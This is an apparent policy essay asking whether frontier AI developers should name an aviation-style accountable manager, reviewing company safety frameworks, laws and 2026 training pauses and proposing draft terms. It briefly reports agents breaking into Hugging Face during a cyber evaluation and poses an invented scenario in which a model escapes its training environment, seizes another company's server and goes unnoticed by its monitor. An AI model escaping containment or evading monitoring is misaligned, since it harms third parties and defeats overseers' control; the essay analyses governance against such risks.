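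Below the chief executive, several people each do part of the safety manager's job. OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). OpenAI also has a head of safety systems. Johannes Heidecke was leaving that post in July 2026 and Saachi Jain was to fill it temporarily, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which cites Wired.

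The same reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was important for safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That is a reasonable aim, and an executive who runs research can change that research more easily than an outsider can. But Glaese has to judge her own work, as would an airline's safety manager who also ran flight operations.

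The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's structure may change again soon. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page, so the 2025 text still seems to be in force.

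### Google DeepMind and Meta

At Google DeepMind, the people with public names mostly advise. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page names chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams that run them. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a separate AGI Safety Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.)

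Google (2026) says in its annual account of responsible AI that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, but its description of the forum doesn't identify anyone with final authority. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements the forum.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is dated 17 April and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

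Meta's public account is even vaguer. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three stages, in which the company anticipates risks, evaluates and mitigates them, and decides what to do. Meta says a centralised review involves "senior decision-makers" but doesn't say which ones. It released the framework on 8 April alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

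The table below compares the four companies.

| Company and document | Person designated for safety | Final decision on training and release | Advisers | Board's role | Control of money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | RSO, not named in the policy | Chief executive and RSO together | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Normally told afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk is central | RSO oversees the allocation of resources, but control isn't shown |
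| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025, and Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | No individual in the legal document | Chief executive or a designee | Safety Advisory Group | Committee oversees decisions and can delay a release | Decision-maker resources the framework, but wider control isn't stated |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No single person publicly identified | Launch Review forum for releases, unclear for training | Responsibility and Safety Council, AGI Safety Council | Some Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council | Not shown |
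| Meta: Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 8 April 2026 | No single person publicly identified | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Centralised review | Unclear | Not shown |

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

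The safety chapter asks companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

- oversight, normally by a committee of the board or another independent body
- ownership, by executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research
- support and monitoring, by at least one executive who doesn't run that work, such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, by an internal or external auditor or someone similar

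The executives who own the risk are the nearest equivalent to an accountable manager, and the executive who monitors it resembles a more senior safety manager. But several people can share ownership, and the code doesn't require that any of them control the company's whole budget or that the company publish their names. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document, so the EU's AI Office may know more than the public about who holds each responsibility.

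The code's provisions on resources come closer to aviation's rules. It asks the company's management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team without computing power can't test a model properly. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin, and somebody had to agree to spend that on safety instead of on training or customers. Still, ensuring that a risk officer gets resources is different from letting one accountable person allocate them.

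### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must outline the developer's governance structures, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. The law doesn't require the developer to name a senior person responsible for safety, and the developer pays any fines.

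OpenAI's answer, that one of its companies is responsible, therefore seems to be enough. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law because its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and has a different scope. When it announced the framework, Anthropic praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. This is useful while nobody knows which measures work best, but it is less obvious why a company needs flexibility over whether to say who is in charge.

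SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for implementing their safety protocols. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 1047 and the later SB 53, but SB 53 left this requirement out.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act largely follows California's wording on internal governance and appears to have dropped the requirement to designate senior personnel. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

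Even the earlier versions were weaker than the aviation rule. "Senior personnel" could mean a group, and a head of compliance with no say over research could have qualified. But these versions would have forced each company to decide, before anything went wrong, which people were responsible.

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework mentions it, so neither shows whether a developer would have to name a responsible person under it.

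### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

These would be useful at a company that lacked them, but none of the three specifies who inside the company must fix a problem. This is because a board committee oversees decisions and an auditor checks them afterwards.

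The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no authority could use the accord to limit what the company trains or sells. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and in October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The government has therefore named one person to answer for the accord, but the accord doesn't seem to require the companies to do the same.

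### Who decided the 2026 pauses

An inspector at an airline would ask the accountable manager when they last stopped an operation and why. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, so the same question is a fair way to test who answers for safety at each company.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training while it tightened its safeguards. Glaese said people could not continue their work until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also spoke at a press briefing about the urgency of the work. Both explained the policy, but neither is reported to have said who ordered the pause.

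In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), which draws on the company's 18 November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Twelve days after that account, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the post *People must remain in control of the future*. They presented the pause as a company decision that had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman's signature on the post suggests that he supported the decision, but it doesn't show whether he made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it.

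Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made the decision to delay independently of any security incidents. The public reports attribute these decisions to Anthropic as a whole. Its policy points to the chief executive and the RSO, but also says the company might pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover, and doesn't specify who would decide then.

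The pauses are good evidence that someone at each company can stop expensive work, but they reveal little about who that person is. Many airlines' accountable managers have never had to prove they have that power. Knowing who holds it at AI companies will matter more if OpenAI adopts its own proposals. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Somebody would have to read each document and decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous. In November it also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking AI workloads and stopping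 them quickly, which is most useful when everyone knows who may use it.

### How the designated people measure up

The FAA's four tests for an accountable manager, in section 5.25(a), don't legally apply to AI developers, but they can show how much the companies have disclosed. In the table, "shown" means a company document establishes the point.

| Person | Final authority | Controls money | Controls staff | Ultimate responsibility for safety |
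|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | No, shared with the chief executive | Not shown | Not shown | Partly: responsible for implementing the policy |
| Anthropic's chief executive | No, shared with the RSO | Not shown in the policy | Not shown in the policy | Not shown |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Shown for decisions under the framework, subject to the board | Partly: resources the framework | Not shown in full | Partly: accepts or rejects safety recommendations |
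| OpenAI's vice president of research and safety | Not shown | Not shown | Partly: safety teams report to her | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind | No one designated publicly | No one designated publicly | No one designated publicly | No one designated publicly |
| Meta | No one designated publicly | No one designated publicly | No one designated publicly | No one designated publicly |

Only OpenAI's decision-maker demonstrably passes a test, and that result depends on ignoring the board's power to intervene. The FAA would probably ignore that power, since airlines' chief executives also answer to boards. But the framework lets the chief executive designate someone else, who might have the final say on a release without being able to reassign staff or computing power to make it safer.

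The table probably makes AI developers look worse than they are. Chief executives usually control budgets and hiring, and nothing suggests that Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei is an exception. Mark Zuckerberg would probably pass the first three tests more easily than most airline bosses, because he runs Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. But no document makes him answer for the safety of Meta's models.

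Google DeepMind is the hardest to judge. It is part of Alphabet, which pays for its staff and data centres. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could be in much the same position as Tarn Air's chief executive before the parent company guaranteed the safety budget, or he could have all the money and computing power he needs. That depends on how much he can spend without Alphabet's consent, whether Alphabet can overrule him if he cancels a release, and who decides when a safety team and a product team want the same chips. Google hasn't published any of this, nor have the other three companies published the equivalent.

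## Whether AI developers should have an accountable manager, and how to define the role

Anthropic and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) both want the law to make each frontier AI developer name an officer who answers for its safety framework. Neither would require that officer to control the company's money and staff, as an airline's accountable manager does. The case for adding that requirement is fairly good, but it is weaker than in aviation because AI developers hold no certificate that an authority could limit.

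### Who has proposed what

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) would have required large developers to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for following their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) repeats the idea with a "corporate officer primarily accountable" for carrying out the framework. Neither document mentions the officer's budget, staff or power to stop anything. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer would probably meet both descriptions, but so would a compliance lawyer with no say over research.

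ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. It also proposes that government examiners work permanently inside each company, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest American banks.

ARI has also published a fictional account of how this would work at a company called Unicorn AI, whose named officer is its Chief Safety Officer. Federal testers discover that Unicorn's new model is better at hacking than the company had found in its own tests, and an examiner sends the officer a letter giving seven days to respond. Unicorn halts internal use of the model, as its framework requires, while it repeats the tests and adds safeguards. It is unclear from the story who releases the staff and computing power for this work, whereas at an airline the equivalent letter would go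 to someone with the authority to release the resources needed.

In the best-known comparison with aviation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should model AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of dangerous ones. According to the National Academies, the FAA also certifies personnel and the practices of the companies that design, build, maintain and fly aircraft. Amodei's proposals on regulation draw mainly on the certification of aircraft themselves and don't include a named executive.

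OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring an annual outside audit of each large developer's internal controls and governance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block their release. Developers would still decide whether to release a model, which makes it more important to know who makes that decision, but OpenAI doesn't propose that they name a responsible person. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that most of what OpenAI's system needs to work, including measurement methods and institutions to assess developers, doesn't exist yet.

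A different approach comes from corporate risk management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that senior managers each own specific risks, while a chief risk officer advises and challenges them but makes no risk decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they have an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources". It scored the Emirati company G42 at 25% on this criterion because G42's framework describes several similar posts but no risk officer. Of these proposals, this criterion is the closest to aviation's requirement for resources, though the resources are for the adviser rather than the person who decides.

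Other writers have looked to aviation for different lessons:

- The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommends that AI teams learn from crew resource management, the training that helps airline crews communicate and challenge their captain.
- *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reporting risks to others would bring AI closer to aviation's norms.
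- Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons for industry groups from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares how aviation, nuclear power, food and pharmaceuticals manage risk.

### The case for the role

A developer's teams often compete for computing power. Suppose the safety team needs 10,000 chips for two weeks to find out whether a new model can evade its monitoring. The head of research is using them for training, and the head of product has promised them to customers. All three have a reasonable claim, so somebody above them has to choose. If that person is also accountable for the model's safety, turning down the safety team has personal consequences for them as well as a commercial benefit.

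The role would also make it harder to spread responsibility across several people. The EU's code of practice lets several executives share ownership of a risk. After an incident, the head of research could say that the safety team had not objected, and the safety team could reply that it never had the chips to run the relevant test. Aviation's rules address this in advance by giving one person the power to settle such disputes.

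An auditor would also know whom to question. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused important work in 2026 without saying publicly who had ordered the pauses. An auditor could ask an accountable manager, then check the answer against emails and computing logs. If the manager didn't know, that would also be a useful finding.

The aviation evidence only partly supports these arguments. Nobody has measured whether one accountable manager makes airlines safer, and Boeing's executives had the money and authority to fix the factory's problems but didn't. The same could happen at an AI developer because, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns, managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news and filter out bad news. The role can ensure that somebody is able to act, but that person depends on other parts of the system to learn when action is needed.

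### The case against it

#### No certificate stands behind the role

If Tarn Air's parent company refuses to let the chief executive spend money on safety, the authority can raise a finding, set a deadline and eventually stop the airline from flying. California can only fine an AI developer, up to $1 million per violation. A company that loses $200 million for every month its training run is idle would lose $1 million in less than four hours.

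Governments have other powers that can stop a model reaching customers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU market or withdraw it, and can fine the developer for refusing. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). But these powers are a clumsy way to change who controls the budget inside a company.

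Anthropic suggests something closer to a certificate. One of its options would let a government agency bar a developer from deploying more models until it had corrected certain violations. But the listed violations concern missing reports, inadequate evaluations and dangerous models, so appointing a powerless officer would not count as one, though it could easily be added.

The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify AI developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, so they would have good reason to keep their certificates. However, because the scheme is voluntary, the developers that most need an accountable manager might not join.

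This objection points to a real limit on what a named executive can achieve today. Without a power to restrict the company's work, naming one would mostly tell outsiders whom to ask. That is worth doing because it requires very little, but it isn't equivalent to the aviation rule.

#### The chief executive has the strongest commercial motive

The person with enough power to be accountable manager usually also has the most to gain from continuing to develop and release models. A chief executive may own a large stake in the company, have promised investors a new model by spring, and believe that a less careful competitor will get ahead if the company pauses.

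Airlines have the same problem. Aviation's rules leave the motive in place and check the chief executive through a safety manager, internal auditors and a regulator that can make unsafe operation more expensive than delay, as the FAA did when it limited Boeing's production.

AI developers face weaker outside checks than aviation companies do, so they need stronger internal checks. This is the best reason to depart from the aviation model, in which the safety manager only advises.

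#### AI provides fewer precursors

Tarn Air makes enough landings each month for its safety manager to notice when unstable approaches become more common. A frontier developer may start only a few large training runs a year, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to learn what usually precedes them.

AI developers can measure some precursors of serious incidents, such as how often their agents try to get around a restriction per million tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and ARI treats the incident as an early sign of worse ones. But if a developer replaces its model every four months, monthly counts provide only four readings before the average describes a model the company no longer uses, so alert lines based on that average would mean little.

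Risk is also harder to rate for AI. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site from shortly after GPT-4's release, argues that carmakers' method of rating dangerous faults can't work for language models because nobody fully understands what the models can do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also acknowledges that researchers lack a detailed account of how severe harms would happen. An AI system could cause harm during training, before anyone has data on how it behaves in use, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous once it flies.

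Aviation has always relied on operating experience as well as prediction. The National Academies note that safety concerns keep emerging in operation even after the most rigorous risk management. An AI developer can rely less on learning from operation, because the first serious failure could be much worse than an unstable landing approach.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from alert levels, but it is a weak objection to having an accountable manager. When the data aren't enough to decide whether to continue, somebody has to use their judgement, and it matters more who that person is. The argument does limit what an audit can establish, because an auditor could often show that the accountable manager's role was "operating", in EASA's terms, but would struggle to show that it was "effective".

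#### A name may replace real controls

If legislators required an AI developer to name an accountable manager, everyone involved could believe that naming someone had dealt with the problem. If something later went wrong, the company could dismiss that person and change nothing else.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, including her lesson that blame is "the enemy of safety". Leveson wants investigators to work out how the whole system contributed to an accident instead of looking for a culprit. The paper still accepts individual accountability and recommends balancing it with safety through a just culture.

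An airline can be required to have an accountable manager and still give that person little practical control. This may have happened at the airlines involved in the Manx2 and Helios crashes.

An AI law should give the accountable manager powers as well as name them, and should keep everyone else's duties in place. *14 C.F.R. § 5.23*, part of the FAA's SMS rules, keeps every manager accountable for their own area, which includes advising the accountable manager on how well the SMS is working and what needs improvement. An AI law that named one officer and omitted the other managers' duties would be worse than the aviation rule, and might well be worse than a law that named nobody.

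### Three designs and a $200 million decision

The objections bear differently on three ways of arranging the role.

| | Chief executive as accountable manager | Safety officer without budget control | Chief executive, plus an officer who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls money, staff and computing power | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Who decides on a risky step | Chief executive | Chief executive, after advice | Chief executive, unless the officer blocks it |
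| Who can reverse the decision | Board | Board | Only a board committee can lift a block |
| Who officially answers for the result | Chief executive | Safety officer | Chief executive |

Suppose an invented developer, Oxbow AI, is three months into a training run. The model is practising software tasks in a closed environment when it finds a way onto the internet and takes over another company's server. Oxbow stops the run that day, and its engineers close the gap within a week, but they can't explain why the monitoring system raised no alarm. The safety team wants to delay the run by a month, at a cost of $200 million, to rebuild and test the system. The head of research wants to resume immediately and have staff watch the logs.

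An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of decision-maker matters. Suppose the extra month would cut the chance of a much worse escape from 6% to 1%. Such an escape would cause $10 billion in damage, of which Oxbow would bear $1 billion and other people would bear the rest.

Expected benefit to Oxbow = 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

Expected benefit to everyone = 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

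Waiting would cost Oxbow $200 million and is worth only $50 million to it, but it is worth $500 million to the world. Nobody could estimate these percentages with much confidence, but better estimates wouldn't remove the conflict, because most of the damage would fall on people outside Oxbow.

#### With the chief executive as accountable manager

Oxbow probably resumes. The chief executive hears the safety team, signs a written acceptance of the risk and assigns staff to watch the logs. This is still better than an anonymous company decision, because the chief executive can't later claim that somebody else approved it.

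The chief executive can also look for a cheaper way to reduce the risk. Moving 40 engineers from product work might get the new monitor finished in two weeks, and the delay would cost about $100 million. But the chief executive doesn't have to try this, and an honest person who looks only at Oxbow's accounts would resume.

#### With a safety officer who has no budget

The safety officer recommends waiting, but the chief executive resumes the run anyway. The officer can't hold the run, move the engineers or reserve chips for testing. If the model escapes again, the accountable person named in Oxbow's framework is the officer, who argued against resuming.

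Every large developer should have a safety officer as an adviser. Making the same person accountable is a mistake, because it gives the company somebody to blame while the chief executive keeps all the power. The wording that Anthropic and ARI propose would let a developer name either the safety officer or the chief executive as the accountable person.

#### With an officer who can block the chief executive

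The officer blocks the run and writes down the condition for lifting the block: the new monitor must detect the original escape and at least nine of ten variations on it. The chief executive can accept the condition or appeal to a board committee, which must meet within seven days. The run stays stopped during an appeal, and a full week's wait costs about $47 million even if the committee overrules the officer.

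Now the chief executive has a strong reason to move the 40 engineers. If they meet the condition in two weeks, Oxbow loses $100 million instead of $200 million and restarts with a monitor that has passed a test. This design makes the most of the chief executive's control of resources, because funding the fix is the quickest way to resume.

This arrangement has three weaknesses. The chief executive may treat the officer's silence as approval, so the terms should state that it isn't. The officer may also become too cautious, because an unnecessary block is harder to recognise than a disaster. Finally, the board may want the run to continue as much as the chief executive does. Sending the committee's written reasons to a government authority would help with this last problem, but only if the authority reads them and can act.

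A more basic objection is that blocking work is itself a risk decision. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that the person who gives advice should not make risk decisions, because making a decision and then judging it creates a conflict of interest. An officer who can stop work but never authorise it has much less of a conflict, because they have no earlier approval to defend.

An airline can probably do without a block like this, because an aviation authority can ground it if the accountable manager gets a decision wrong. Until an AI authority has similar powers and enough inspectors to use them, developers should choose the third design. Anthropic is already close to that design, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, but it would need a rule for when they disagree. For disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI sensibly suggests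 halting the work until somebody resolves them.

### Draft terms for the role

A legislature could turn this design into law, or a developer could adopt most of it voluntarily. "The authority" below means whichever public body supervises the developer.

1. **Who qualifies.** The developer names one person, publicly and to the authority, who has final authority over its frontier models, subject to the block below. That person controls the money, staff and computing power that the work requires.
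2. **Scope.** The role covers training, internal use and release. It begins when the developer plans a training run and ends when it stops using and supplying the model.
3. **Duties.** The accountable manager may not delegate setting the limits of acceptable risk, funding the safety framework, deciding whether to resume work after a serious incident, or signing the annual statement of compliance. An independent officer, whom the board appoints, may block training, internal use or release, and only a board committee may lift the block.
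4. **Records.** The developer keeps each major decision, with the evidence, rejected options and objections, until five years after it stops using and supplying the model.
5. **Outside audit.** Each year, an auditor whom the authority chooses traces a sample of decisions and interviews the accountable manager alone. The report goes to the board and the authority.
6. **Removal.** The authority may require the developer to replace an accountable manager who lacks the necessary powers or seriously neglects the duties. The developer may appeal to a court.

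The table compares what supports each term in aviation with Californian law and the EU's code.

| Term | What the aviation rule relies on | Whether AI law supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Prior approval in Europe, inspection in the United States, and a certificate in both | No. Developers describe their governance or allocate responsibilities, but needn't give one person control |
| Scope | The certificate, which defines the operations it covers | Partly. Both cover some risks from internal use, but neither requires permission to train |
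| Duties | Binding lists of duties, which inspectors can enforce | Partly. The EU code asks management to oversee resources, but several people can share the duties |
| Records | Fixed retention periods and inspectors' access | Partly. California makes developers keep unredacted copies of published safety documents for five years |
| Outside audit | An authority with its own inspectors | Partly. The EU code accepts an internal or external auditor, and California doesn't require an audit |
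| Removal | Pressure on the certificate, or a direct power in Australia | No |

The first term is hardest to apply to a developer that belongs to a larger group. Google DeepMind's chief executive would qualify if Alphabet guaranteed the money, staff and chips that the safety framework needs, and promised not to reverse a decision to stop work. If Alphabet wanted to keep those powers, its own chief executive would have to be the accountable manager. The guarantee should include chips because a safety team's budget is little use if another division has already reserved them all.

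A law would also need a threshold for which companies it covers. ARI would cover a developer that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations but require over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A start-up with little revenue that spent $150 million to train a very large model would be covered only under ARI's test. ARI's financial threshold is better for this purpose because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, and naming a founder as accountable manager costs a start-up almost nothing.

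The draft goes further than some of the proposals by including training. ARI's fictional regime doesn't license training runs, and OpenAI's mandatory evaluation comes before public release. The draft doesn't require a licence either, but it makes one person accountable for the run. Starting at the planning stage also follows the advice in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* to do most risk management before the final training run, when there is time to build safeguards and less pressure from a release date.

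Some accountable managers in aviation already perform these duties. At Gold Aviation Services, an American operator, the accountable manager chairs the safety board and accepts or rejects any risk above the department managers' authority. For AI, the annual signature could build on Anthropic's proposal that each developer certify its compliance every year, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Requiring the accountable manager to sign personally would make it harder to treat the certificate as a routine legal form.

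The retention period needs an exception for models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. The developer can stop supplying such a model, but other people may keep running it for decades. A fixed minimum of ten years from release would be simpler to enforce.

Of the proposed audits, ARI's permanent examiners would be best placed to trace decisions, because they would see arguments as they happened instead of reading the minutes a year later. But in ARI's story, a team of 10 to 12 works at one developer. Supervising a dozen companies would therefore take about 130 people, not counting the specialists who test models, so an annual audit is more realistic at first. Having the authority choose the auditor would address Anthropic's concern that developers will seek out the most generous evaluator.

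Removing an accountable manager would be hardest at a company controlled by its founder. Meta's board, for example, couldn't easily take authority over AI away from Mark Zuckerberg. If a regulator removed him as accountable manager, Meta would have to give his successor real control of training and release, or the successor wouldn't meet the first term. The regulator would also need the power to halt new training runs and releases until the company had appointed someone with that control.
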